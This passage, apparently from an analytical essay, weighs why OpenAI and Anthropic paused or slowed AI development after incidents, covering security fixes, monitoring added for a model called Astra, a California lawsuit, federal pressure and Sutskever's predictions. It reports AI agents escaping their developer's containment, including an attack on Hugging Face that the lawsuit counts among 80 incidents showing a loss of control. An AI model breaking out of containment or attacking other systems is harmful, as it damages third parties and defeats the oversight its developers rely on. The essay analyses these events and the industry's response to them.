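Fear of catastrophe is only one explanation for what the companies did. The need for better security explains the two OpenAI pauses at least as well. A company that cannot contain its own agents puts its data, networks and customers at risk, and has to stop and repair the damage even if it never thinks about human extinction. Both pauses ended once OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs, so they looked more like stops to fix a fault than a decision to slow development.

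The changes went beyond security. OpenAI added monitoring for Astra on 7 August because it thought the model might be capable of serious attacks, not because Astra had carried one out. It also began to require stronger evidence that models were aligned throughout training, a requirement that a better sandbox alone would not have met.

Legal exposure probably mattered too. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The lawsuit came long after the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen the risk of one in July. Lawsuits may also make a company less open. Anything an outside evaluator finds in its internal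 messages could help a plaintiff, which is one possible reason for keeping evaluators out of Slack.

Judging by the dates, official pressure explains some of the developers' actions better than others. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, which gives every developer a reason to show that it is careful. The White House accord may have influenced the programme OpenAI announced in November, but it can't have prompted Altman's original pledge, which came 17 days before the accord. Altman made that pledge in response to Amodei, as one would expect in a race to the top.

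Selling shares could make a company more careful or less. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, when a scandal could have put off investors. But investors also want growth, which a delay puts at risk. Also in October, Anthropic let METR publish without its approval, although a damaging report could have hurt the sale. Anthropic may have been confident that METR would find nothing terrible, but a company that cared only about its share price would still have had good reason to wait.

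### Sutskever's prediction after the incidents

Sutskever was largely right that developers would become more paranoid, at least in the case of OpenAI. It accepted continuing costs for monitoring, stopped training twice and shelved a model that might have sold well. His explanation, that the power of AI would change people's minds, holds up less well. Astra's abilities did alarm OpenAI, but it took an attack on another company to expose how much of its own work OpenAI had not been monitoring.

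The record gives weaker support to his expectation that fierce competitors would work together. The companies endorsed each other's statements, and two of them gave the same evaluator access. None is known to have delayed a model because a rival had delayed one. In assurance-game terms, the companies have begun to say they would slow down if the others did, but have not yet given each other enough evidence to act on those statements.

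He also expected governments and the public to demand action. California and many of the developers' employees did. The federal government intervened over particular models in the summer but then chose a voluntary accord. Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump went to Shenzhen to argue against global rules.
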